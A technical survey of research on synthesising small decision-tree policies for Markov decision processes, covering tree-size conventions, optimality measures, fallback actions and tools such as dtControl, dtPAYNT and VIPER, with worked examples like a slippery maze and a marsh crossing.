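# Synthesis of Small Decision-Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes

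## Markov decision processes, policies and the size of a decision tree

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of decisions whose outcomes are partly random. At each step, a decision-maker picks an action, and the model gives the probability of each possible next state. Researchers in planning, control and software verification use MDPs to model robots, network protocols, inventory and games. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

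For models with finitely many states, standard algorithms compute a best possible policy efficiently, but the result is a table with one row per state or, if reinforcement learning produced it, a neural network. According to *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026), a table with millions of rows may not fit on an embedded device, and engineers are reluctant to maintain or certify a controller that they cannot understand. A small decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action, would solve both problems if a good one exists and can be found. Since about 2015, a line of research, much of it in formal verification, has worked on finding such trees and measuring how much performance they lose.

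### The model, the policy and its value

An MDP M has a finite set S of states, an initial state s₀, a finite set Act of actions and a transition function P, where P(s, α, s′) is the probability that taking action α in state s leads to state s′. The function is partial because some actions may be unavailable in some states. Act(s) denotes the set of actions available in s.

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses a children's board game as its example. Four trees carry four pieces of fruit each, and a raven walks towards the orchard. The die has a face for each kind of fruit, a face with a basket and a face with the raven. A fruit face lets the players pick a piece of that fruit, the basket lets them pick whichever fruit they like, and the raven face moves the raven one step. The players win if they clear the trees before the raven arrives. A state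 of the MDP records the fruit left on each tree, the position of the raven and the current throw, which makes around 22,500 states. Nearly all of them offer a single action, and the players have a choice only after throwing a basket.

A deterministic memoryless policy is a function σ that assigns each state s one action σ(s) from Act(s), regardless of what happened earlier. More general policies may depend on the whole history or choose actions randomly, but for the objectives below, some optimal policy is deterministic and memoryless.

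Once σ has fixed every choice, only chance remains. What is left is the induced Markov chain M[σ], which moves from s to s′ with probability P(s, σ(s), s′). The value of the policy is a number computed from this chain. If the aim is to reach some set G of goal states, the value is

V(σ) = Pr(M[σ], started in s₀, eventually enters G).

To calculate it, give every state s an unknown x(s). Set x(s) = 1 for states in G and x(s) = 0 for states from which the chain cannot get to G. For all others,

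x(s) = Σ_s′ P(s, σ(s), s′) · x(s′).

This is a system of linear equations, and V(σ) is x(s₀). Replacing the fixed action σ(s) with a maximum over all actions in Act(s) turns these equations into Bellman equations, whose least solution gives the best value any policy can achieve.

The other common objective is discounted reward. Each step pays a reward R(s, α), and a factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less:

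V(σ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · R(s_t, σ(s_t)) ], with t = 0, 1, 2, …

OMDT, introduced by Vos and Verwer in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), maximises this quantity over trees of limited size. In *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2025) instead add up rewards without a discount and note that their objective covers the discounted one. A discounted objective can be converted by making the process stop at every step with probability 1 − γ, so that a reward t steps away is collected only with probability γ^t. Expected time to a goal is also an undiscounted sum, with 1 added per step, but it is minimised rather than maximised.

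Research in this field mainly uses two kinds of program. A probabilistic model checker, such as Storm or PRISM, takes a formal description of an MDP and a property, builds the states and transitions, and computes the required probability or expected reward, along with a policy that attains it. An SMT solver, such as Z3, takes a logical formula with arithmetic and either finds values for the variables that make it true or proves that none exist.

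### Trees, and three ways to miscount them

In practice a state is an assignment of integers to named variables, such as the coordinates x and y of a robot. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) defines its trees over such variables. Each inner node tests whether v ≤ b, where v is a variable and b an integer. States that pass the test go to the left child, and the others go to the right. Each leaf specifies an action. Every state reaches exactly one leaf, so a tree of any size defines a policy for the whole state space, and the tree's value is the value of that policy.

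The depth of a tree is the number of tests on its longest path from root to leaf. A tree with a single leaf has depth 0 and prescribes the same action in every state. Because every test splits on a single variable, the states in a leaf form a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. So a policy, however good or bad, needs only a small tree if a few large boxes cover the regions where it takes the same action, and a large tree if the action keeps changing between neighbouring states.

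A binary tree with i inner nodes has i + 1 leaves, so it has 2i + 1 nodes in total. A tree of depth k has at most 2^k − 1 inner nodes, but a shallower tree can have more nodes than a deeper one. For one model of the FireWire protocol, Andriushchenko and colleagues found an optimal tree of depth 4 with 14 inner nodes. For the same model, the established tool dtControl, which learns a tree from a given policy, produced a tree of depth 7 with 12 inner nodes.

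Published tree sizes are not directly comparable, because some papers count only inner nodes and others count all nodes. Andriushchenko and colleagues report inner nodes for their tool, dtPAYNT. Heck and colleagues count all nodes for theirs, SMPMC, as do Kinská and colleagues for dtControl 2+ε. SMPMC tries trees with N = 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 15 nodes, of which (N + 1)/2 are leaves, so its largest trees contain seven tests. The best-known reduction by dtPAYNT, on a model of a shared communication channel (csma) with 1.5 million states, was from 236 inner nodes to 22, or from 473 total nodes to 45. On the Pnueli–Zuck protocol for mutual exclusion among five processes, dtPAYNT and dtControl 2+ε both produce a single leaf, which is reported as size 0 for dtPAYNT and size 1 for dtControl 2+ε.

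Baseline figures from different papers should not go into one table column, even after conversion to the same unit. For the older dtControl on that same protocol, Andriushchenko and colleagues report 1,258 inner nodes, or 2,517 in total, whereas Kinská and colleagues report 171,373. The difference in input probably explains the gap. Andriushchenko and colleagues first deleted the states that the policy never reaches and the states with only one action, while Kinská and colleagues let the tool learn a decision for every state.

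Trees can also differ in the tests they use. dtControl 2+ε may use tests on linear combinations of several variables, or conditions taken from the model's source code. One such test can replace several plain ones, but may be harder to read than all of them together.

### A slippery maze

Andriushchenko and colleagues give a small example that distinguishes two easily confused problems. A robot starts in the bottom left corner of a maze and has to find the exit in as few steps as possible. It can move in four directions. Each move has a 10% chance of taking it into an unintended neighbouring cell, and a robot that walks into a wall stays where it is. Because of these unintended moves, every cell is reachable under every policy, so none can be ignored.

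Storm computes a best policy, which in this maze is unique and needs 12.8 steps on average. The smallest tree that represents it has depth 4. A tree of depth 2 has at most three tests and four leaves, and the best policy that such a tree can represent needs 13.3 steps on average. This is half a step, or about 4%, more than the optimum, but the robot needs at most two tests to choose an action instead of four.

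The loss is small because the depth-2 policy acts badly mainly in an area that it generally steers the robot away from. The walls in the upper left corner form a rough staircase, and getting through it efficiently takes different actions in adjacent cells, which a tree needs extra splits to represent. The depth-2 policy chooses actions only crudely there. In the cell x = 1, y = 2, for example, it sends the robot right, into a wall, and the robot will most likely stay in that cell until it slips into the one above. This poor choice affects the policy's performance only when the robot enters that cell.

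Policy mapping is the problem of finding a decision tree of depth k that induces exactly a given policy σ, if one exists. Solving it for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on until a tree is found yields the shallowest tree for σ. The value of σ does not affect the result. The shallowest tree for the 12.8-step policy has depth 4.

Policy synthesis under a size bound takes the MDP and a bound k, and searches all trees of depth up to k for the one whose policy has the best value. For k = 2, the result is the 13.3-step tree. Mapping could have produced that tree only if given the 13.3-step policy, which an ordinary solver would not normally return because it is not optimal. Synthesis is harder in practice because it has to judge every candidate by its value as well as its shape, and finding optimal trees is NP-hard under several notions of optimality.

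In the maze, the smaller tree gives a worse policy. Often a smaller tree is just as good, because many models have a large number of optimal policies and a solver returns whichever one its tie-breaking selects. Kinská and colleagues illustrate this with two states, s and t. Going left from s or right from t leads to the goal, and the other two moves lead from one state to the other. A solver may well return "left in s, right in t", which takes a tree of three nodes. "Right everywhere" takes one node and also reaches the goal with probability 1, since going right from s leads to t. Andriushchenko and colleagues found a larger effect in their experiments. On some models they found an optimal policy that fits in a tree of depth 2, although the one returned by Storm did not fit even in depth 5.

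A policy that takes an optimal action in every state can still fail to be optimal, so the tree cannot choose freely among the optimal actions. Right is an optimal action in s because the robot can still reach the goal from t, and left is an optimal action in t because the robot can still reach the goal from s. Under a policy that combines the two, the robot moves between s and t forever, and the value is 0. Whether a tie is harmless depends on how the other ties are broken, so a search that exploits ties has to check the policy as a whole.

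### Two scales for what a small tree loses

To compare losses across models, Andriushchenko and colleagues use a normalised value. Let V* be the value of an optimal policy and V_rand the value of the policy that picks uniformly among the available actions in every state. For a tree T,

normalised value of T = (V(T) − V_rand) / (V* − V_rand).

Random play scores 0, optimal play scores 1, and a policy worse than random scores below 0. The same formula works when the aim is to minimise, since the numerator and denominator both change sign. If random play is already optimal, the denominator is 0 and the score is undefined. Kinská and colleagues give the example of a self-stabilising protocol by Israeli and Jalfon, in which the system stabilises with probability 1 under every policy.

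Kinská and colleagues themselves work with ε-optimality. A policy is ε-optimal if its value, measured from the initial state, differs from the optimum by at most ε:

|V(T) − V*| ≤ ε.

A normalised value of 0.99 and an ε of 0.01 are different requirements, although both can be read as "within one per cent". Normalised value measures the loss as a share of the gap between random and optimal play, while ε measures it in the units of the objective. Suppose random play reaches the goal with probability 0.90 and optimal play with probability 0.95. A normalised value of 0.99 then requires a probability of at least 0.9495, whereas an ε of 0.01 allows a probability as low as 0.94, which is a normalised value of only 0.8.

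With expected times, the normalised criterion can be the looser one. Suppose, for illustration, that a random walk through the maze took 212.8 steps on average, 200 more than the optimum. The depth-2 tree, at 13.3 steps, would have a normalised value of 0.9975 and pass a threshold of 0.99, but its gap of 0.5 steps from the optimum would be fifty times the tolerance ε = 0.01. The normalised criterion is stricter when the gap between random and optimal play is below 1, as it nearly always is for probabilities, and looser when the gap is above 1.

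Because ε-optimality is measured from the initial state, an ε-optimal policy may act badly in states that the process rarely or never visits, and much of the saving in size comes from this freedom. Kinská and colleagues demonstrate this with a robot on a hillside that must reach a repair site without hitting obstacles and slides south on 10% of its moves. The tree that dtControl 2 built for the optimal policy has 33 nodes. Using information about the model, such as the fact that the robot never enters the column x = 0 under that policy, cut the tree to 21 nodes without making the policy worse. Allowing a loss of ε = 0.001 cut it to five nodes and three rules: go up to the top edge, then right to the far edge, then down. The smaller tree is slightly worse because a robot going up can repeatedly slide down towards an obstacle that it would have avoided by stepping right.

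### The fallback action

One convention remains, and it accounts for some of the most striking size figures. A leaf covers a whole box of states, and some of them may not offer the action that the leaf names. The older dtControl ruled this out, so its trees had to spend tests on working out which actions were available where. Both dtPAYNT and dtControl 2+ε permit it. If the action is missing, the policy takes the fallback action, a uniformly random choice among the actions that the state does offer:

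P(s, fallback, s′) = (1 / |Act(s)|) · Σ_α P(s, α, s′), with α ranging over Act(s).

In dtPAYNT, a leaf may also specify this random choice explicitly. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that adding this fallback action to the model does not change the optimum. Any policy that uses it corresponds to a randomized policy in the original MDP, and no randomized policy there can do better than the best deterministic one.

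The orchard game shows why trees shrink. A tree can consist of the single leaf "choose an apple". When the players have to throw the die or move the raven, that action is unavailable, so the policy chooses at random among the available actions. There is only one, so the players make the required move. After a basket, they take an apple if there is one and a random fruit otherwise. This leaf therefore gives a complete policy for all 22,500 states, though probably not the best one. The tree needs no tests for states with a single action, and needs them elsewhere only where a random choice would make the policy worse.

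On a version of the Israeli–Jalfon protocol with a million states, dtPAYNT found a single-leaf tree with the optimal value, while dtControl produced a tree with 393,000 inner nodes. Kinská and colleagues obtained single-node trees on 18 of their 38 benchmarks at ε = 0.01. The small trees reflect the benchmarks as much as the tools, because in nearly half of those 38, one favoured action plus random play comes within 0.01 of the best possible value.

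The convention requires that whatever executes the policy know which actions are available and be able to pick one at random. Kinská and colleagues consider this natural, since even "do nothing" is an action that the model has to include, but their tool lets users switch off the reductions that depend on it. Readers also can't tell from the tree what happens in the states where the fallback applies. The reported value still doesn't overstate the tree's performance, because the induced Markov chain includes the random choices and any harm they do lowers the value.

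## Trees learned from a computed policy, 2015 to 2025

Verification researchers first used small trees to explain bugs. If a deterministic program violates a property, one run that ends in the error proves it. For an MDP, the property is usually a bound, such as "the error occurs with probability at most 0.1". A single run cannot show that the bound is violated, but a policy under which the error occurs too often can. *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015) treats such a policy as the counterexample. A programmer who wants to repair the model needs to know which of its decisions lead to the error, and these are hard to find when the policy is a table with half a million rows.

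### Weighting states by simulation

The method starts from a policy that reaches the error with nearly the highest possible probability. PRISM can supply it, and so can a solver that explores only the parts of the model that its simulations visit. The policy may allow several equally good actions in a state and choose among them at random. Each state s then gets an importance:

Imp(s) = Pr(the run visits s, given that it reaches the error).

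If a state s has importance 0, a different decision there cannot make the error less likely. To estimate the importance of other states, Brázdil and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations that reached the error and counted how many of them visited s. If the count is n, every action available in s enters the training data n times, labelled "good" if the policy allows it and "bad" otherwise. C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees, splits these data and then prunes the tree by merging leaves that few examples reach. Decisions in frequently visited states survive pruning because the data contain thousands of copies of them. A binary search finds the strongest pruning that keeps the policy's value within 1% of the optimal value.

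The resulting trees had between 1 and 35 nodes. A model of zeroconf, a protocol by which devices choose their own network addresses, had 89,586 states and gave a tree of 7 nodes. The policy for a share-trading model with 35,893 states took 27 nodes, compared with 783 for a binary decision diagram, which tests one bit at a time and is the usual compact format in verification. A mutual-exclusion model with roughly 10¹³ states, far too many to store in memory, gave a tree of 19 nodes. These counts are not comparable with those of later tools, because these trees classify state-action pairs as good or bad and can test the action as well as the state.

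The zeroconf tree can be read in full. It labels actions as good or bad for someone who wants an address conflict to persist. Receiving a reply to a broadcast is always bad, detecting the conflict is good only after a certain clock has passed zero, and every other action is good. The conflict can therefore persist if a host detects it too late.

Brázdil and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. For the two mutual-exclusion models, they obtained no tree without both the weights and the restriction to runs that reach the error, but keeping either one was enough to get a tree. On the larger of these two models, counting each visited state once gave a tree with 17 nodes, compared with 19 when states were weighted. On the share-trading model, it gave 37 nodes, compared with 27.

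The method's weakness is that the tree may choose badly in states that the simulations miss. Suppose that 1,000 states each occur in one out of 20,000 runs that reach the error, and never two in the same run, so that 5% of those runs include one of them. About 600 of these states will not appear in 10,000 simulations, and if the tree chooses badly in all 600, the policy loses 3% of its successes. Kinská and colleagues, who reimplemented the method because the original code is unavailable, report that it sometimes yields a tree that is not ε-optimal. Brázdil and colleagues measured the loss of each tree they published, so the sizes they report are valid. But the method gives no guarantee in advance, and when a tree fails the check, the user has to start again.

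### Greedy splitting in dtControl

*dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) takes as input policies for physical systems, such as a heating system or a car, that a synthesis tool has proved safe. One wrong action could void the proof, so the tree must agree with the policy in every state. The aim is therefore to fit the training data perfectly, which machine learning normally tries to avoid.

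The procedure is recursive:

1. Write the policy as a table with one row per state.
2. If all rows have the same action, return a leaf with that action.
3. Otherwise, try every candidate test. Each one divides the table into two parts, and an impurity measure rates how mixed the actions in the parts still are.
4. Put the test with the lowest impurity into an inner node and repeat the procedure on each part.

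The procedure is greedy, since it never revisits a test once chosen. For large tables, some shortcut of this kind is hard to avoid.

The default impurity measure is Shannon's entropy. If n_B of the rows in a table C have the label B, then

H(C) = −Σ_B (n_B / |C|) · log₂(n_B / |C|).

This is 0 if all rows agree, and 1 if two labels are equally common. A test that divides C into C₁ and C₂ gets the average of the two entropies, weighted by size:

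score = (|C₁| / |C|) · H(C₁) + (|C₂| / |C|) · H(C₂).

As a small example, take a robot on a grid four cells wide and two high. The exit is above the top right cell, every move succeeds, and the robot should leave in as few steps as possible. A solver returns this policy:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | right | right | right | up |
| y = 0 | up | up | up | up |

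The test y ≤ 0 separates the two rows of the grid. The bottom row is pure, so its entropy is 0. The top row has three "right" and one "up", so its entropy is −¾ · log₂ ¾ − ¼ · log₂ ¼ = 0.811. The score is ½ · 0 + ½ · 0.811 = 0.406.

The competing test x ≤ 2 separates the last column, which is pure, from the other six cells. Those six have three "up" and three "right", so their entropy is 1 and the test scores ¾ · 1 + ¼ · 0 = 0.75. The remaining tests, x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 1, score above 0.9. The algorithm therefore picks y ≤ 0, makes the bottom row a leaf, and splits the top row with x ≤ 2. The finished tree has five nodes.

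The 2020 paper gives the score as an unweighted sum. This would rank these two tests the same way, but on other tables it can favour tests that split off one or two states at a time. The weighted formula comes from *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021), which also compares other measures. On a zeroconf policy, entropy produced a tree with 367 nodes and the similar Gini index one with 374, while counting the rows outside the majority produced one with 7,243.

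### Choosing among allowed actions

Synthesis tools often return a permissive policy, which lists several allowed actions per state. In the grid, such a policy would allow both "right" and "up" in the first three cells of the bottom row, because the robot needs three moves right and two up and can make them in any order. dtControl can preserve all the choices by treating each set of actions as a separate label, which again takes five nodes. Alternatively, it can determinise the policy by choosing one allowed action per state, so that more states share the same action.

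The 2020 version does this with a rule called MaxFreq, which counts how often the table allows each action and gives each state the allowed action with the highest count. In the grid, six cells allow "right" and five allow "up", so the six cells with x ≤ 2 get "right" and the other two get "up". The test x ≤ 2, which was not chosen before, now has a score of 0, and the tree shrinks to three nodes. dtControl recounts the frequencies at every inner node, so a state's action can change during construction until the state reaches a leaf.

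Earlier methods determinised the policy before or after learning the tree. SOS, a 2019 method, works on policies from Uppaal Stratego, a synthesis tool for continuous-time systems. It first builds a tree for the whole permissive policy, then merges leaves from the bottom up where they share an allowed action. According to the 2020 paper by Ashok and colleagues, a drawback of SOS is that it must build the large tree before shrinking it. Merging also mostly affects the lowest nodes and seldom changes the tests near the root.

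MaxFreq greatly reduced the size of the tree for a building with ten rooms and heaters in two of them. The permissive policy covers 26,244 states. An exact tree needed 8,648 inner nodes, and a tree for a policy determinised in advance needed 2,703. With MaxFreq, the tree needed three. These nodes test the temperatures of only two rooms, so the other eight do not need sensors.

MaxFreq still fixes the actions before it compares the tests, a restriction that version 2.0 removes. Ashok and colleagues give an example with six states in two columns. All states in the left column allow a, all in the right column allow b, and four of the six also allow c. Because c is the most frequent action, MaxFreq assigns it to those four states and then needs two tests, although a single test separating the columns would be enough. The newer impurity measure is based on how many states in each part share an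 action, so version 2.0 finds the single test. On seven policies for physical systems, version 2.0 gave smaller trees in five cases and trees of equal size in the other two, where the old trees had three and seven nodes.

Determinising keeps a policy safe, because every allowed action is safe. But the policy may no longer reach a goal, because the rule may choose an action that never leaves the current state. Determinising can also greatly worsen performance. In a cruise control model, the car must never hit the car in front and should ideally stay close behind it. The exact tree has 987 nodes and the determinised one has three, but the smaller tree only lets the car slow down to its minimum speed, so it stays safe but fails to follow the car in front.

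### Tests supplied by experts

For the cruise control, Ashok and colleagues found a better way to save nodes. The distance d between the cars changes according to

d_new = d + (v_f − v_o) · t + ½ · (a_f − a_o) · t²,

where v_f and a_f are the speed and acceleration of the front car, and v_o and a_o those of the car behind. Suppose the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the other car accelerates for one more step and then brakes too. If the distance at the end is still above the safety threshold, accelerating is safe now. With this condition as a test at the root, and a similar one for keeping the current speed, the tree has 11 nodes and preserves every safe action.

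Tests on single variables cannot express such a condition, and an automatic search over all formulas is infeasible. dtControl 2.0 therefore lets an expert enter a template like d + (v_o − v_f) · c₀ > c₁. If the expert lists values for a coefficient, the tool tries them all. Otherwise, it fits the coefficient to the data. Users can also set priorities for different kinds of tests. If complicated tests have priority ½ and simple ones priority 1, the tool chooses a complicated test only if its impurity is at most half that of the best simple test.

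How much this helps depends on the expert. For cars, an expert can derive the condition from kinematic equations, but few people could write down the corresponding condition for a communication protocol. The small trees were also useful for checking models. An early tree for the cruise control made the car brake when the car ahead was far away, which exposed a bug in the model.

### Policies from model checkers

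Version 2.0 also reads policies from Storm and PRISM, so it can be run on the MDP benchmarks that later tools use. For 13 of 19 policies, the tree was smaller than both the plain table and the best of 20 binary decision diagrams. The tree for a csma model with 7,472 states had 103 nodes, but the tree for an elevator model with 14,742 states had 9,883, and the tree for a model called cdrive had 2,401 nodes for 1,921 states. A tree must have a separate leaf for each state if every state requires a different action.

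None of these trees could benefit from determinisation, because Storm exports only one action per state and the learner has no alternatives to choose from. Ashok and colleagues suspected that permissive policies from Storm would have given smaller trees here too.

### From small instances to large ones

All of these methods need a solved model. In *1–2–3–Go!*, Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) use trees to avoid this requirement. Most huge benchmark models come from a short description with a parameter, such as the number of stations in a network, and are huge because that parameter is set high. The best decisions are often similar for all values of the parameter, even when the probabilities they achieve differ greatly.

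One of their examples is a chain of k blocks leading to a goal. Each block has two positions. At the first, the agent can step forward or wait, and at the second, it can leave the block or step back. The optimal policy always steps forward at the first position and leaves the block at the second. A tree that tests only the position within the block can express this policy, and it can be learned from the instance with k = 1. The same tree is optimal for k = 10¹⁵, where a table of the policy would have about 2 · 10¹⁵ rows.

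The method first selects a few small instances, often just one or two. Storm solves them, and all decisions in states that the optimal policies reach go into one table. A standard greedy learner then builds a tree from the table, using the Gini index and tests on single variables. If the policies choose different actions in the same state, the method uses the majority choice. Actions need names that mean the same in every instance, because the numbers Storm gives them can change meaning between instances. With three dining philosophers, for example, action 3 means that the first philosopher eats, but with four it means that the fourth one thinks.

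Using the tree as the policy for a large instance turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which is easier to analyse. If the chain is still too large to analyse, it can be simulated instead. For a maximisation problem, the chain's value is also a lower bound on the optimal value.

Azeem and colleagues tested 21 combinations of model, property and parameter, with a limit of one hour and 8 GB of memory per run. They count the results for 13 combinations as near-optimal, to the extent that Storm could still compute the optimum. Learning usually took less than five seconds. The table compares some of the results with those of a method that samples many random policies and simulates the promising ones.

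| Model and aim | Parameter | Optimum | Tree | Sampling | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| csma, some station succeeds (minimise) | 5 stations | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Mutual exclusion, reach the error (maximise) | n = 55,000 | not solved | 0.20 | no result | no result |
| Philosophers, someone eats (maximise) | 34 philosophers | not solved | 1 | 0.49 | 1 |
| csma, all stations succeed (maximise) | 5 stations | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
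| Pac-Man, crash (minimise) | 200 steps | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

The figure of 13 somewhat overstates the method's success. In about half of those cases, including the philosophers, choosing uniformly at random does just as well, so they provide little evidence of what the tree has learned. The first csma property and the mutual-exclusion model are better evidence. For the mutual-exclusion model, the optimum was also 0.20 on every smaller instance that Storm could solve.

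The failures have different causes. A tree learned from networks of two and three stations cannot test the variables of a fourth, so it fails when all stations matter. If the property concerns only some station, the policy can still work with the first three. In Pac-Man, a strategy for surviving a few steps does not help with surviving for 200. Where the parameter is a transition probability, changing it can change the best policy without changing the states, so a tree that tests only states cannot adapt.

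### The limit of copying one policy

Azeem and colleagues pool several policies, but the learner normally receives only one and has to reproduce it, including the choices that the solver made arbitrarily. In the grid, breaking ties in favour of "up" leads to a tree of five nodes and breaking them in favour of "right" leads to a tree of three, although both policies take the minimum number of steps. A better impurity measure would not shrink the first tree, because no tree with single-variable tests can represent that policy in fewer than five nodes.

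The effect can be very large on real models. dtControl 2.0 needed 150,341 nodes to represent Storm's policy for the Pnueli–Zuck protocol, while dtPAYNT's tree has a single leaf. The fallback action explains some of that gap, but even a perfect learner would reproduce the solver's choices. In 2021, Ashok and colleagues suggested, as future work, replacing the policy with an entirely different one that is still optimal, or nearly so, and has a smaller tree.

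## Trees trained by imitation and reinforcement learning, 2018 to 2026

Methods that learn a tree from a table don't work for a video game or a walking robot, because there is no table. The state is a list of real numbers, often only a simulator is available, and the best known policy is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method that turns such a network into a decision tree. Its main aim was verification, since a solver can prove properties of a tree that it cannot prove of a large network.

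### Copying a neural teacher

The network serves as the teacher and the tree as the student. Recording the teacher's runs and fitting a tree to them works badly, because one mistake can take the student to states that the teacher never visits and for which the data contain no examples. VIPER therefore collects data from the student's own runs, as an older algorithm called DAGGER does:

1. Run the current policy, which in the first round is the teacher itself, and record the states it visits.
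2. Label each state with the teacher's action and add it to the data from all earlier rounds.
3. Resample the data so that important states appear more often.
4. Train a new tree with CART, a standard greedy learner, and return to step 1.

After a fixed number of rounds, 80 in one experiment, VIPER returns the best of the trees. The third step is its main addition to DAGGER. For a teacher π, the weight of a state is

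w(s) = V_π(s) − min_a Q_π(s, a).

V_π(s) is the reward that the teacher collects on average from s onwards, and Q_π(s, a) is the same quantity if the first action is a. If the teacher can expect 100 more points, the weight is 1 when the worst action loses one point and 100 when it ends the game. Brázdil and colleagues weighted states by how often runs visit them. VIPER also gives more weight to frequently visited states, since they enter the data more often, and multiplies the frequency by the reward that the worst action would lose.

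Bastani and colleagues illustrate the problem with a corridor. The teacher walks left and, one cell before the end, steps down to a large prize. A slightly smaller prize lies at the right end. The student can only go left everywhere or right everywhere. "Always left" agrees with the teacher in all cells but one and earns nothing, while "always right" disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the full prize. Minimizing disagreements therefore selects "always left". Weighting each wrong action by the reward it loses would select "always right", but VIPER weights each state by the loss from its worst action, regardless of which action the tree takes there. Stepping down in any other cell ends the run with no reward, so nearly all cells get the same weight and "always left" still scores better.

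On real tasks, the weights allowed much smaller trees. In Atari Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as variables, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAGGER needed 7,967. The table gives total nodes.

| Task | Nodes | Tree's score | Teacher's score | Verified property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | robustness at five states |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | never loses, after a repair |
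| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | 200 | 200 | pole stays up for ten steps |
| Half-cheetah (running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | none |

Toy Pong replaces the opponent with a wall. Its rules and the tree are both piecewise linear, so Bastani and colleagues could write "the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and does not return there within 40 steps" as a formula and pass it to the SMT solver Z3. The tree had played perfectly in 50 test games, but Z3 found a losing one, in which the ball starts near the edge and the paddle moves back and forth but misses it. They tried two fixes, adding a test at the root that prescribes a safer action in that region and slightly lengthening the paddle. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

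The other proofs cover less. The tree's robustness at a state is the largest amount by which all variables can change without changing the tree's action. Computing it took under three seconds for each of five states. Reluplex, a verifier for neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds at four of those states for a network trained on the same game, and timed out at the fifth. But robustness at five states is little evidence of how the tree plays. For cart-pole, in which a cart balances a pole, the proof covers ten time steps and a linear approximation of the physics. A separate three-node tree, with a linear formula in each leaf, provably returns the pole to upright from a small region around that position. Bastani and colleagues had to train this tree to imitate a classical controller instead of a neural network, because neither the network nor the tree that imitated it was stable.

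A tree with 769 nodes is too large for a person to follow, though a solver can handle it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always list the tests that lead a VIPER tree to an action, but that people cannot work through a deep tree themselves.

### Letting failed proofs direct the training

Bastani and colleagues repaired the Pong tree by hand. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) made the verifier's failures part of the training. Their student is a short program, which in its simplest form computes a force as a weighted sum of the state variables. The systems are continuous, such as pendulums and lines of cars, and the property to be verified is that the system never enters an unsafe state.

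Random search first adjusts the program's numbers until its output is close to the network's along the program's own runs, with a large penalty for unsafe states. A solver then looks for a polynomial E over the state variables such that

- E ≤ 0 in every starting state,
- E > 0 in every unsafe state, and
- E never increases from one step to the next.

If the method finds such a polynomial E, the region where E ≤ 0 is an invariant, meaning that the system starts inside it, cannot leave it, and meets no unsafe state there. If it finds none, the method halves the range of starting states around one chosen start and trains again. Once a proof succeeds, any starting state outside the invariant counts as a counterexample, and the method trains another program for it. This loop is a form of counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), which proposes a candidate, tries to verify it, and uses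 any failure to choose the next one. The result is a chain of rules, "if the state is in the first invariant, use the first program, otherwise try the second", which is a lopsided decision tree with polynomials as tests.

For an oscillator with position x and velocity y, the first program was 0.39x − 1.41y. Its invariant did not contain the starting state x = 2.249, y = 2, so the method trained a second program, 0.88x − 2.34y. The two invariants together cover all starting states, but neither program alone is proved safe for all of them.

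The method produced a verified program for each of 15 systems with up to 18 variables. Eleven programs needed one rule, and the others needed two to four. Zhu and colleagues let the network act until its next move would leave the invariant, and then the program takes over. For a pendulum, the network alone caused 60 unsafe cases in 1,000 runs. With the program as a safeguard there were none, and the program intervened 65 times in five million steps. Used alone, the programs took longer than the networks to reach a steady state, almost three times as long for cart-pole.

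The proofs are sound, but the loop may run forever, and a program without a suitable polynomial may still be safe. The rules are also hard to read, since each condition for the pendulum is a polynomial with 13 terms.

### A path that no small tree can follow

Both methods assume that a good student resembles its teacher. This assumption holds when the student can copy the teacher almost exactly, but a small tree often can't. Suppose a robot must cross a marsh on four stepping stones, numbered x = 0 to 3. From stones 0 and 2 it must step left, from stones 1 and 3 it must step right, and any wrong step sinks it. On stone 0 it can also turn back and take the road, which gets it across with probability 0.8.

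The optimal policy uses the stones and succeeds with probability 1. Its action changes at every stone, so a tree needs three tests to represent it. A tree with fewer tests that uses only "left" and "right" picks the wrong action on at least one stone, and the robot always sinks. The best tree with at most two tests is the single leaf "road", which has a value of 0.8.

No imitation method can find this leaf, because the teacher never takes the road. The label "road" therefore never appears in the data, however the method weights the states and however many rounds it runs. Even a perfect tree learner would not help. The teacher's action on stone 0 is right only for a policy that can also follow the teacher on the other three stones.

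Vos and Verwer make this argument in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* using the game Frozenlake. An agent crosses a 12 × 12 sheet of ice with holes in it, and each move has a two-thirds chance of slipping sideways. They gave VIPER an optimal teacher, which reached the goal in 92% of 10,000 runs, so a bad teacher cannot explain the results. VIPER's tree of depth 3 reached the goal in 11% of runs. OMDT, which optimises the tree's own value, found a tree of the same depth that reached it in 66%.

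VIPER's tree used some of its eight leaves to choose actions in the right part of the lake, where the teacher often goes but the tree hardly ever does. It had none remaining for avoiding the holes on the left. VIPER's data collection probably contributes to this, because the first round comes from the teacher's runs and VIPER never discards data. Vos and Verwer note that imitation reaches the optimum in the limit, but only if the student can represent the teacher's policy.

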